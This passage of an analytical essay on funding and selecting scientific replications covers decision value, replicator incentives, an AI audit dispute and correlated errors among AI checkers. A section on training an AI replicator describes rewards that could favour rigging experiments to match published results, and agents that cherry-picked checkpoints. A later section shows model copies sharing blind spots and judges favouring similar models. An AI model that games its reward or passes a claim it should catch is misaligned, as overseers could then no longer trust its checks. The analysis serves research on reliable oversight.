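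The value of the check is the difference between these two outcomes. If people would have used the claim anyway, the check saves them an expected loss of (1 − p)L. If they would have left it alone, the check lets them gain pV. In either case, the value is the smaller of the two amounts:

value of a perfect check = min(pV, (1 − p)L)

With V = L = 100, checking a claim that is 90% likely to be true is worth 10, and checking one that is 50% likely is worth 50. Doubt matters less when the stakes are unequal. For a medical treatment that gains 100 when it works and loses 1,000 when it doesn't, checking the claim is worth 90 at p = 0.9 and 50 at p = 0.5. The value peaks at p = L/(V + L), which is 91% here. At that probability, using the claim and ignoring it have the same expected value.

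Real checks make mistakes. If a true claim passes with probability t and a false one with probability f, people who act on the result get ptV − (1 − p)fL on average. The check is worth this amount minus what they would have got without it, or zero if that is negative, because they can ignore the result. The table uses V = L = 100 and two replicators from earlier examples. The careful one confirms 90% of true claims, and RECLAIM's strongest agent confirms 41%. Both are assumed to confirm 5% of false claims.

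| Chance that the claim is true | Perfect check | Careful replicator | Agent with code, data and weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 30 | 23.5 | 8.8 |
| 50% | 50 | 42.5 | 18 |
| 70% | 30 | 21.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.5 | 0 |

The careful replicator's check is worth almost nothing for the 90% claim, because a failure would lower the claim's probability to 49%, where using it and dropping it are about equally good. The agent's check is worth nothing for the 70% claim, because the claim would still be 59% likely to be true after a failure and people would still use it. But a pass from the agent would raise the 30% claim's probability to 78%, high enough for people to start using it, so the agent's check is more useful for doubtful claims than for accepted ones.

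The payer should then divide the value of each check by its cost. If one check is worth 50 and costs $5,000, while others are worth 10 and cost $500 each, a budget of $5,000 buys either the first check or ten of the others, which are worth 100 in total.

### Replication value and information gain

Isager and colleagues define a claim's replication value as its importance multiplied by the uncertainty about it. Uncertainty ranges from 0 for certainty to 1 for even odds. They call this value essentially identical to the "expected value of perfect information", the decision-theory term for the quantity derived above. In one of their examples, importance depends on the online attention a paper gets, and uncertainty is 1 − 2|0.5 − p|, where p is a prediction market's estimate of the probability that the claim will replicate. This expression equals twice the smaller of p and 1 − p, so it ranks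 claims in the same order as the formula above when V and L are equal. They acknowledge in a footnote that a fuller model could treat the two kinds of error differently.

Replication value also assumes that a replication removes all doubt about a claim. The ranking can still be right if replications remove about as much doubt from high-scoring claims as from low-scoring ones. It goes wrong when the doubt comes from a poor study design, such as a comparison with a weak baseline, because a replication that copies the design leaves the doubt in place. Isager and colleagues therefore suggest also considering how much a particular replication would reduce uncertainty and what it would cost.

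*A Bayesian decision-making framework for replication* (Hardwicke, Tessler and colleagues, 2018) puts more weight on what a replication would teach. Isager and colleagues describe its inputs as the strength and credibility of the existing evidence and how well the study design can distinguish between competing hypotheses. A design that can't distinguish between them yields no information and isn't worth repeating. Hardwicke and colleagues also suggested considering the value of the research topic.

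The topic's value matters because information doesn't always affect decisions. Information is often measured in bits, where one bit is the amount needed to settle a question with even odds. The careful replicator's check yields about 0.62 bits for a claim at 50% and 0.24 bits for one at 90%. By information alone, the second check is worth more than a third as much as the first, but in the table it is worth about 1% as much.

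### Testing a formula based on citations

Probabilities and stakes are hard to estimate for thousands of papers, so *Replication value as a function of citation impact and sample size* (Isager, van ’t Veer and Lakens, 2025) proposes a rough substitute: a paper's citations per year divided by the square root of its sample size. Citations and small samples serve as proxies for importance and uncertainty, respectively. The score only produces a shortlist, which someone reads closely before choosing what to replicate.

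To test the score, Isager and colleagues compared 167 psychology studies that other researchers had replicated with 4,071 studies from meta-analyses. The replicated studies had a median score of 1.01, compared with 0.22 for the others. They had more citations per year (a median of 9.25 against 2.67) and smaller samples (57 participants against 113). However, the citation counts date from 2020, after the replications had been chosen, and some replications may have attracted citations to the original papers. The comparison also shows only which studies researchers choose to replicate, and they may choose badly. Isager and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and note that nobody has a direct measure of what a replication was worth.

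Pittelkow, Field and van Ravenzwaaij (2025), in *Thinking beyond RVCN*, tested the citation score on two sets of psychology results that they and their colleagues had already screened for replication, first by using Bayes factors to find ambiguous evidence and then by reading the papers more closely. The score had almost no correlation with the Bayes factors (−0.09 and −0.12). In one set, the studies recommended for replication had a lower median score than the rest (0.42 against 0.88), and in the other, both medians were 0.40. A payer who shortlisted studies by citation score could therefore have excluded many that a careful reader would have picked.

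In their response to the commentaries, Isager and colleagues argue that the two methods measure different kinds of doubt. One study with 16 or 17 observations per condition and 303 citations scores high on their formula. Its Bayes factor of 126 leaves little doubt that there is an effect, but the size of that effect is still very uncertain. Another study, with 213 participants and 123 citations, scores low even though its p-value of 0.0481 is barely significant. Someone who gives credit for showing that an effect exists should be more interested in the second study, while someone who requires a minimum effect size may learn more from the first.

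### Citations, doubt, use and chance

The invented claims below show how much the simple selection rules can disagree. Each claim gains or loses the same amount depending on whether it is true.

| Claim | Citations per year | Chance that it is true | Gain or loss from using it | Value of a perfect check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Famous and often confirmed | 200 | 97% | 1,000 | 30 |
| Obscure and doubtful | 1 | 50% | 10 | 5 |
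| Part of many later projects | 10 | 80% | 500 | 100 |

Selecting by citations picks the famous claim, selecting by doubt picks the obscure one, and selecting by use in later work picks the third. A random draw has an average value of 45, which is higher than the value of selecting by citations or by doubt. The example exaggerates the differences, since researchers often cite the claims they use. But they also cite claims for other reasons, and people can buy citations. Isager and colleagues point to research suggesting that findings unlikely to replicate tend to attract more citations.

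Use in later work is closer to what the payer wants to know, because it shows who would be harmed if the claim were false. In *Replication Value Increases With Transparency, Test Severity, and Societal Impact*, Bekkers (2025) argues for considering a claim's effect on society instead of its citations. One proposal for research that courts rely on is to count references in legal documents. The market for AI agents' findings described earlier also selects by use, since a finding's first royalties trigger a replication. But use takes time to appear, and by then other people may have built on a false claim.

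Random selection is the best way to find out how often a field's claims replicate. A sample chosen for its doubtful claims would make the field look worse than it is. FORRT's *Choosing the Target Study* also distinguishes projects that assess a whole field from those with other goals.

Some researchers reject formal rules altogether. Zwaan and colleagues, whom Isager and colleagues quote, argue that personal interest and expertise should guide replications, as they guide original research. This is largely how researchers already choose. Pittelkow and colleagues report that, in their earlier survey, researchers often chose replications because the topic interested them and considered feasibility very important. That may suit researchers using their own time, but someone paying for replications has no reason to expect volunteers to check the claims with the most at stake.

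### How SCORE's sample stopped being random

The mix of disciplines in SCORE changed even though the programme started with a random sample (see table). The team drew 3,900 papers with claims from 62 journals, balanced by journal and year, and made 1,500 of them eligible for replication. Researchers started replications of 198 papers and completed 164.

| Stage | Papers | Psychology | Political science | Education |
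| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papers with claims | 3,900 | 24.4% | 14.1% | 11.4% |
| Eligible for replication | 1,500 | 24.6% | 14.1% | 11.5% |
| Replication started | 198 | 32.8% | 9.1% | 7.1% |
| Replication completed | 164 | 35.4% | 9.1% | 7.9% |

The mix of papers barely changed until the organisers had to match papers with research teams. The choice then depended on the teams' availability, skills and budgets. An eligible psychology paper had a 16% chance of a completed replication, compared with 7% for an eligible political science paper. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* identifies feasibility within the available time and money as the main influence on selection.

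The replication rate of about 49% may therefore not apply to the 1,336 eligible papers without a completed replication. Expensive studies might be more or less reliable than cheap ones. If SCORE's verdicts had determined credit, about 96% of the original 3,900 papers would have had no verdict.

Replicators can check more claims if they use existing data. For 66 of the 164 papers, they found suitable data that the original papers hadn't used. Of those 66 papers, 51% replicated, compared with 48% of the papers that needed new data. Disciplines differed in which kind of data they used, so the similar rates don't prove that the two methods are equally strict.

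### What authors can predict

If a rule selects only the most valuable checks, authors can predict which claims nobody will check. Isager and colleagues suggest that a journal could promise to publish any replication of its own papers whose score is above a fixed threshold. That would encourage replicators, but if credit depended on the same threshold, an author with a large sample and an unfashionable topic could be confident of not being checked. If unselected claims get full credit, authors have as much incentive to game the claims they expect to fall below the threshold as they would without any checks.

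Withholding all credit from unselected claims creates the opposite problem, because authors will then try to get selected. They could buy citations or, since the formula gives smaller samples higher scores, double their score by collecting a quarter of the data.

Random selection is unpredictable but wasteful. If only 10% of claims attract interest, as in the earlier comparison with publishing first and replicating later, about nine in ten random checks go to claims that hardly anyone uses. Random checks by themselves also do little to deter false claims. If the payer checks 10% of claims and gives the rest full credit, a false claim still earns 90.5% of the full credit on average.

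### A mixed rule and credit for unselected claims

A payer can combine the two approaches. Suppose it can afford 90 checks for the 450 claims announced in the earlier example. It could check the 50 claims with the highest value per dollar, plus 40 drawn at random from the remaining 400 after the authors have finalised their claims. Every claim then has at least a 10% chance of being checked.

The deterrent depends on how much credit teams receive for the 360 unselected claims. The table shows the average credit a team receives for a claim in the random pool, assuming the careful replicator does the checks.

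| Credit for an unselected claim | True claim | False claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full credit | 99% | 90.5% |
| No credit | 9% | 0.5% |
| No credit, but ten times the credit for a claim that is drawn and passes | 90% | 5% |
| The pass rate of the same team's randomly checked claims | 90% | 5% |

The last two options give the same averages as checking every claim. Giving tenfold credit could work for an AI agent's training reward, although the reward would be much noisier, with the standard deviation for a true claim rising from 0.3 to 2.9 times the normal credit. Tenfold credit would work badly for people, who can't live on a salary paid one year in ten, and for journals, which can't publish the same paper ten times.

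It is more practical to pay for each unchecked claim at the team's own pass rate. If a team has 40 claims in the pool and three of the four drawn at random pass, each of the other 36 earns 75% of full credit. A false claim lowers the team's expected pass rate, and so its expected credit for its other claims, even if nobody ends up checking it. On average, a claim adds the same credit whether the payer selects it for its value or leaves it in the random pool, so authors gain nothing by seeking or avoiding selection. The payer should calculate the rate only from random draws, because the claims it selects for their value may be unusually doubtful.

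Four checks give a very rough estimate, though. If a team's claims would pass 79% of the time, the observed rate would typically be off by about 20 percentage points. Combining several years of checks would help established teams but not new ones. The payer also has to weight each claim by the credit at stake, or a team could offset one important false claim with a few trivial true ones. And because the pass rate describes the team rather than any one claim, an unselected claim should still be labeled as unchecked.

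Some of the claims drawn will be impossible to check, as many of SCORE's were. If the payer replaces them with easier ones, researchers who make hard-to-check claims no longer risk a check. If the payer counts them as failures, it penalises research that needs rare data or expensive equipment. The payer could instead release part of the credit after a weaker check, such as rerunning the code, and keep the rest in escrow until someone can attempt a replication.

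## Who replicates, and what they are rewarded for

After choosing a claim, a payer has to find someone to check it. The original authors know the work best, but they have the most to lose if the claim fails. An outsider may start with no stake in the result, but gains a stake as soon as one verdict pays better than the other.

### How much the original authors should help

Papers leave out details, so replicators often need help from the original authors. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, recorded how much help the cancer biology project received with the 193 experiments it planned. They rated authors as very or extremely helpful for 41% of experiments and minimally helpful for 9%. For another 32%, the authors were no help or never replied. These authors already had their credit, so answering took time and could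 only put their results at risk. If their credit depended on the replication, more of them would probably answer, but they would also have more reason to influence it.

Psychologists have argued over whether replications fail because replicators ignore the original authors' advice. The Reproducibility Project: Psychology repeated 100 published studies and asked the original authors to review the plans. In *Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"*, Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016) pointed out that 59.7% of the replications whose protocols the original authors had endorsed succeeded, compared with 15.4% of the others. They took this as a sign that many replications failed because they did not follow the original studies closely enough.

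Anderson, Bahník and colleagues (2016) replied that the comparison showed only a correlation. Authors who doubted their own finding may have been less willing to endorse any attempt to repeat it, in which case endorsement would predict the result without affecting it.

*Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) tested whether revising protocols through peer review makes replications more likely to succeed. It took ten replications from the Reproducibility Project: Psychology whose designs the original authors had criticised in advance. Only one of the ten had found a significant effect. The researchers ran the old and revised protocols side by side in three to nine laboratories per study. The revisions made little difference. The median correlation was 0.05 with the revised protocols and 0.04 with the old ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. However, the sample was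 only ten findings, nearly all of which had already failed to replicate once, so expert advice might still help with a typical claim.

*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2022) tried to measure the value of the original authors' help by experiment. Some laboratories followed a protocol that the original authors had advised on, while others designed their own from the published paper. All tested whether thinking about death makes people defend their own culture more strongly. Across 17 laboratories and 1,550 participants, neither group found the effect. Help can't reveal an effect that isn't there, so the experiment couldn't show whether the original authors' help matters.

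Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski disputed even that failure in *A Word of Caution about Many Labs 4* (2020). They argued that an earlier version of the analysis had departed from its preregistered plan, and that following the plan revealed an effect in the laboratories the original researchers had advised. Pyszczynski had co-written the original study. Haaf, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2020) then reanalysed the data under many rules for which laboratories and participants to include. Most of their analyses gave evidence against the effect, and their estimates of its size ranged from 0.03 to 0.18 standard deviations.

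A payer still has good reason to consult authors, since a result can depend on an unwritten condition, as it did with Loewi's winter frogs. It is best to consult them before the replicator collects any data, so they can supply missing details and put their objections in writing instead of finding new ones after a failure. An author who expects the replication to fail could refuse to approve any protocol, so an outside reviewer should have the final say. The replicator should then work without the authors, and any condition they added should become part of the claim.

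### Three ways to pay a replicator

Suppose a replicator can earn a fee of 100 and a careful check costs 20 in time and materials. In the earlier example with gaming, the careful replicator passes about half of the announced claims. The table shows the replicator's average earnings after costs from checking carefully and from making up a verdict without doing any work.

| Payment rule | Careful check | Invented failure | Invented success |
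| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay only for overturning a claim | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| Pay only for confirming a claim | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Pay the same for either verdict | 80 | 100 | 100 |

Few replicators would invent a result. It is easier to try several reasonable analyses and report the one that is rewarded. Under the first rule, a replicator who tries five independent analyses of a true claim, each with a 10% chance of failing, will find at least one failure 41% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because analyses of the same data tend to agree. Under the second rule, repeated attempts make false claims more likely to pass, as in the earlier example of an agent that tries five times.

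The one real advantage of rewarding replicators for overturning claims is that it gives them a reason to test the claims they think are weakest and to keep looking after the obvious checks find no problems. If they are rewarded for confirmations, they will choose safe claims, where a check is least useful.

The organisers of the ICML 2026 challenge rewarded full confirmations and falsifications equally, which removes the reason to prefer one verdict. Replicators still have a reason to skip the work, because in the example an invented verdict earns 20 more than a careful check.

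To close that gap, the payer can repeat some of the checks and penalise replicators whose verdicts are contradicted. A second careful check would contradict an invented verdict about 50% of the time and an honest one about 14% of the time. If a contradicted replicator forfeits the fee and a deposit of 400, the payer has to repeat about 12% of checks to make honest work the better choice. Honest replicators would lose about 8 per check on average, so the fee has to cover this loss.

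A payer can also mix in claims it already knows to be true or false. If half of these are false, someone who passes every claim will misjudge half of them, while the careful replicator will misjudge 7.5%. This method needs no second replicator, but it is practical only where convincing false claims are easy to make, as with software.

None of these rules gives much extra reward for finding a well-hidden mistake. The payer could add a bonus for identifying a specific mistake that someone else can confirm, such as a line of code that drops half the data. This bonus would be hard to win with a careless experiment, because failing to reproduce a result that way doesn't identify a mistake in the original work.

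### What journals reward

Replicators want publications and attention as well as the payer's fee. Galiani, Gertler and Romero (2017), in *Incentives for Replication in Economics*, counted only 11 replications in the top 11 empirical economics journals over six years. They argue that journals mostly want replications that overturn a result, which tempts replicators to find or claim mistakes. They propose that journals commission the check themselves, after conditionally accepting a paper and before publishing it. A paper's chance of being selected should not depend on its author, topic or result. The proposal covers only checks of the original code and data. It rests on a theoretical model, so it doesn't show how real replicators would respond.

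*Publication Biases in Replication Studies* (Berinsky, Druckman and Yamamoto, 2021) looked for the same preference in political science by giving professors descriptions of hypothetical studies. The professors favoured significant results, preferred original studies to replications, and preferred replications that contradicted the earlier study, which the paper calls a "gotcha bias". The two biases about replications were notably smaller than the familiar preference for significant results. The professors were saying what they would do with invented studies, and real editorial decisions could differ.

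A replicator who wants a replication to fail has many ways to make it fail. *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* (Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien, 2019) illustrates this with a dispute over voter turnout. An earlier study, with Bryan as lead author, had reported that asking people about "being a voter" instead of "voting" raised turnout by 11 to 14 percentage points. Political scientists repeated it on a large scale and found no effect. Bryan and his co-authors reanalysed the new data and argued that the failure depended on the replicators' choices in design and analysis. They added that preregistration doesn't solve the problem, since a replicator can preregister a design that is unlikely to find the effect.

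The replicators had already tried to answer the objection that their first elections were too unimportant for the wording to matter. Gerber, Huber and Fang (2018) ran another large experiment in more competitive elections and again found no benefit. Each side had staked its reputation on its own answer, so a payer should not have let either Bryan or the replicators choose the analysis that decided the credit.

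### Training an AI to replicate

When the replicator is an AI, the reward rule can shape the replicator itself. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (August 2026), from the AI company Inherent, describes Replica, a set of 310 tasks drawn from 100 well-known papers. In each task, an agent gets a paper with one results figure blacked out, and has an hour and one seventh of a powerful graphics chip to run the experiment and draw the missing figure. If the original experiment is too large, the agent has to design a faithful smaller version.

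The company used 242 of these tasks to train Faraday, a fairly small language model that directs a much larger coding agent. For each task, one AI model writes a rubric without seeing the original figure, and Faraday never sees the rubric. A second model, acting as judge, then gets the rubric, the original figure, Faraday's files and a full record of its work. It has ten minutes to inspect them and can rerun the code. The judge gives a score from 0 to 1 on each of five criteria:

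- how closely the new figure matches the original
- how well the result supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing budget
- whether the agent followed its instructions and didn't cheat

The company runs the judge three times and averages the five scores across all the runs to get the reward. Faraday makes eight attempts at each task, and training strengthens the behaviour in attempts that score above the average for the eight. The judge also estimates how much each step contributed, so the useful steps receive more of the reward.

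The first two criteria reward agreement with the published result, so training could teach an agent to confirm it. Suppose a claim is false. An honest attempt that scores 1 for method, budget and integrity but 0 for agreement would earn 0.6. An attempt that rigged the experiment to match could earn 1.0 if the judge missed it. If the judge caught it and gave 0 for method and integrity but still credited the match, it would earn 0.6, so rigging would never score worse than honesty. With seven honest attempts and one undetected rigged one, the group's average would be 0.65, so training would reinforce the rigging and discourage the honest work.

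How often this happens depends on how many of the claims are false, or fail at a small scale. For famous papers that share may be low, and the rewards would then mostly favour real replication. But an agent that learns from such papers would get little practice at reporting that a claim has failed.

The company's own observations are more encouraging. In one task, Faraday's coding agent tried to build a network by hand because training had failed. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly, while another agent steered its network towards the desired behaviour and picked a favourable checkpoint. The company suggests that judging whole attempts afterwards gives agents a less fixed target to exploit than an automatic score does. But it picked its examples from the tasks where the judge had put Faraday furthest ahead, so they don't show how Faraday usually behaves.

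The judge's scores are also uncertain. When human experts ranked attempts at the same task, the judge ranked about 60% of pairs in the same order as the experts, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Two experts agreed with each other on about 65%. For this comparison, the company chose the tasks on which two versions of the judge disagreed most, so agreement may be higher on ordinary tasks. Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of tasks from fields it had not trained on, according to the judge's scores.

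One could test Faraday directly for a bias towards confirmation by giving it altered papers with claims known to be false and counting how often it confirms them. The company has already written 10 task variants with changed claims for another purpose, although it had not validated the judge on them. For training, whoever sets the reward could keep the three criteria about how the agent works and replace the two about agreement with a score for reaching the correct verdict on claims already known to be true or false. They would also have to guard against a replicator that shares a model with the claimant.

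*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* warns against treating a failed replication by Faraday as evidence against a paper, because Faraday failed to replicate several results that the company trusts.

### An anonymous audit before a tax vote

In October 2026, a dispute in economics showed how hard it is to judge a check when nobody knows who ran it. The website *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman* presents an AI audit of 138 papers by two economists known for their work on inequality and for supporting higher taxes on the rich. Two AI models examined each paper separately, and a third agent tried to refute their findings, looked for problems they had missed and graded the problems that remained. The audit lists 2,035 problems, about 15 per paper, including 147 rated serious enough to change a headline number.

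The economist Tyler Cowen (2026) publicised the audit on 28 October in a blog post also titled *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*. He thanked an anonymous reader for the work and called for a "radical revaluation" of the research and the policy arguments based on it. According to Pielke's *The Coming Replication Revolution*, Elon Musk amplified the post, and Zucman called the audit an "AI hit job" and noted that it appeared six days before Californians voted on a tax on billionaires' wealth. Kelkar (2026), a Berkeley colleague of Saez and Zucman, reports in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* that Zucman also replied that his and Saez's code and data are public and that other researchers have scrutinised their work for years.

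Both sides had interests in the vote. An opinion column, El Espectador's *Proposición 40*, says Cowen shares institutional affiliations with some of the wealthy people who would have paid the tax. Zucman campaigns for such taxes, and nine days before Cowen's post he publicly urged Musk to pay more, according to Common Dreams' *Top Economist Says Elon Musk Needs to 'Pay More Taxes'* (2026). The auditor's interests are unknown. Voters rejected the tax, with 53% against, but that doesn't show the audit influenced them.

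The audit's conclusions are milder than the reaction to it. Pielke reports that the audit divides the 147 serious problems into 53 defects and 94 contested choices, and that it found nothing severe enough to overturn a paper's core result outright. Zucman also objected that many of the "errors" are choices of method, according to El Espectador.

Errors that a reader can check need different treatment from disagreements about method. According to the audit, one paper on a British wealth tax assumes that everyone worth more than £100 million pays 0.2% of their wealth in income tax, while the study it cites assumes 1.2% for those worth up to £1 billion. Using the cited figures would lower the paper's revenue estimate from £10 billion to about £8 billion. A reader can check this in the cited study, whatever the auditor's motives. In another entry, the auditor objects that a paper counts all corporate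 tax as paid by shareholders, whereas government agencies assign part of it to workers and other investors. The auditor's judgement matters much more here because the disagreement is about method.

In the audit, 97% of the major and moderate problems with a clear direction made a paper's claim look stronger than it should. This could reflect a bias in the papers, or it could come from the audit's grading scale. The scale measured how far each problem undermined the paper's headline claim, so a mistake that made the claim look too weak would score low. El Espectador reports that the Harvard economist Jason Furman also used AI to check the audit and concluded that the audit was biased.

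Running the same audit on other economists, including some who reach opposite conclusions, would help separate these explanations. Hindustan Times' *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?* describes the nearest comparison, which used a different method. *The Economist* and Refine, a company that verifies research, reviewed 100 randomly chosen papers accepted by the top five economics journals in 2026. Their AI models flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, and one paper in ten had a grave error. It is therefore normal for an AI review to list many problems, even in papers that top journals have just accepted. The share with serious errors was much higher in the anonymous audit, at 69%, but the two projects may have set very different thresholds for "serious".

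Using AI doesn't guarantee a better check either. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 288 researchers in 103 teams. Teams with help from ChatGPT were no measurably better at reproducing social science papers than teams without it, and they found fewer major errors. The audit used much newer models, so it could be more accurate, but outsiders need its working files to find out.

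The auditor did not release the code or data, and Pielke considers that reason enough to ignore the audit. He still expects cheap AI checks to improve science if replicators open their own work to the same scrutiny. Kelkar is less hopeful. He expects hostile checks to lead to endless accusations on both sides, but thinks cooperative ones could be valuable.

A payer could treat the checkable findings from an audit like this as leads, and ask a replicator without a stake to confirm them before transferring any credit. Acting on the verdict as a whole would be unwise. Anonymity can protect a junior researcher who criticises powerful people, so the payer could require a replicator's name, funding and interests for its own records but keep the name from the public. The prompts, code and logs can be public whether or not the replicator is named, and the original authors should have a chance to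 answer before the verdict is final.

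## Replication by copies of the same AI system

A payer who uses one AI agent to check another agent's claim may be running the same model twice. Copies are cheap and fast, but unlike the independent replicator in the earlier example of 1,000 claims, they often make the same mistakes, so ten confirmations from copies may provide little more evidence than one.

### What copies have in common

Copies share weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. If a model did not learn from its training data to recognise a certain kind of data leakage, every copy will miss it. The training data may also include the paper being replicated or its test questions, in which case a copy may be able to produce the published number without a valid experiment.

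Copies of the same AI system may also share a prompt or notes. A replicator that starts from the claimant's notes is likely to repeat the claimant's choices, such as which outliers to drop. *Paper Replication with Coding Agents* reports that in SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of social science reproduction tasks, the wording of the prompt could push agents to search for an analysis that confirmed the claim.

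Shared code libraries are a problem for any replicator. If a function that calculates accuracy has a bug, everyone who calls it gets the same wrong score, including people and models from other developers.

Finally, copies may share a reward. Suppose a developer rewards the claimant whenever the replicator passes its claim, and uses that reward to update weights that both agents share. Lenient checking raises the reward, so training may make the replicator more lenient.

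### How many checks ten copies are worth

If each of n checkers gives a verdict of pass or fail with variance σ², and any two verdicts have a correlation of r, the average verdict has a variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent verdicts has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

effective number of checks = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten copies with r = 0.6 count as 10/6.4, or about 1.6 independent checks. A hundred would count as about 1.66, and no number of copies could count as more than 1/r, or about 1.67.

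The payer has to measure r separately for false claims and true ones to find out whether checkers make their mistakes on the same claims. Across a mixture of true and false claims, even perfect checkers would always agree, because they would all be right.

The formula comes from survey statistics, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies it to panels of language models. The formula describes how much averaging reduces noise, but not the chance that every checker passes the same false claim, which depends on how their mistakes overlap.

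### A blind spot in every copy

Suppose each copy wrongly passes 20% of false claims. Three independent checkers with that error rate would all pass 0.8% of them (0.2³). But if 15 of those 20 percentage points come from a blind spot, a kind of error that no copy ever notices, all three copies pass about 15% of false claims. On the remaining 85%, each copy errs independently about 5.9% of the time, so unanimous mistakes there add only about 0.02 percentage points. The correlation between two copies' verdicts on false claims is then 0.71, which makes the three copies equivalent to about 1.2 independent checks.

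If each copy also passes 90% of true claims, one pass multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 4.5. Three passes from independent checkers would multiply the odds by 91, but three passes from these copies multiply them by only 4.9 to 6, depending on how often the copies also fail the same true claims.

All of this assumes that the claim came from someone else. If the claimant is another copy, it has already looked for errors and missed those in the blind spot, so blind-spot errors are common among the false claims it announces. Suppose it announces exactly the false claims that a checker would have passed. Three quarters of these lie in the blind spot, and a copy passes 76% of them, compared with 20% of false claims from someone else. Requiring three copies to all pass a claim lowers this only to 75%.

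In the example with gaming, researchers announced 240 true claims and 210 false ones. If the false ones had come from this model's oversights, a copy of it would pass about 161 of them and 216 of the true ones. The share of true claims would rise from 53% of those announced to 57% of those that passed, compared with 95% for the careful replicator.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models, in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority of the outputs. The method is most reliable if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether they do. In the experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decided from simulated radar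 data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

Every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

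About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, and that testing may remove individual slips but leave common misunderstandings in place. If so, an AI claimant that tests its work thoroughly before announcing it could leave mainly the errors that its copies also miss.

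Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the method never works.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, while 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs calculated the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

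Using a different agent only slightly reduced identical failures. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of those from the same agent failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 55% of those from different agents. Changing the programming language also left many identical failures, because a program based on a misunderstanding is wrong in any language.

Even so, majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. One bad program caused over half of the failures by single programs, and the other two in a trio could outvote it. The worst trio still failed on 419 cases. Replicators who each rewrite the code can likewise outvote one careless attempt, but a vote can't correct a mistake that most of them make.

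### Models from different developers

Language models from different developers also tend to give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same developer agreed more often, as did more accurate models. One pair of models from Google and Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. A difference in developer is therefore weak evidence that a replicator is independent.

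Shared errors also distort judging. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overrated those less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The ICML 2026 challenge had a similar weakness. It used a single automated judge, so a blind spot in that judge could affect every logbook.

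Earlier studies had found that language models favour their own output. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that they also favour models that make similar mistakes. Nine language models judged written answers without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67%, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions the small Qwen scored 41% and the Llama 51%. All nine judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. This correlation doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher marks.

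The last three rows of the table come from three studies that measured how much independent evidence panels of model judges provide. Kohli used nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence followed from another. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses model judges to validate product labels for online shops, tested 21 judge configurations. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better.

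| Panel | Number of judges | Average correlation between errors | Effective number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Judge configurations for product labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Those three plus three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Those six plus five smaller open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

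When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Rewording the prompt or making the models' answers more random hardly changed the effective number of independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it slightly, to 1.9. A payer therefore can't make copies independent by giving each one a different prompt.

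The studies disagree about how much using a different model family helps. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. In Kohli's main test, the difference was only about 0.05. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different developers were about as correlated as the Gemini models were with each other. They also trained two judges from the same base model with different seeds, and these had a correlation of 0.36–0.39.

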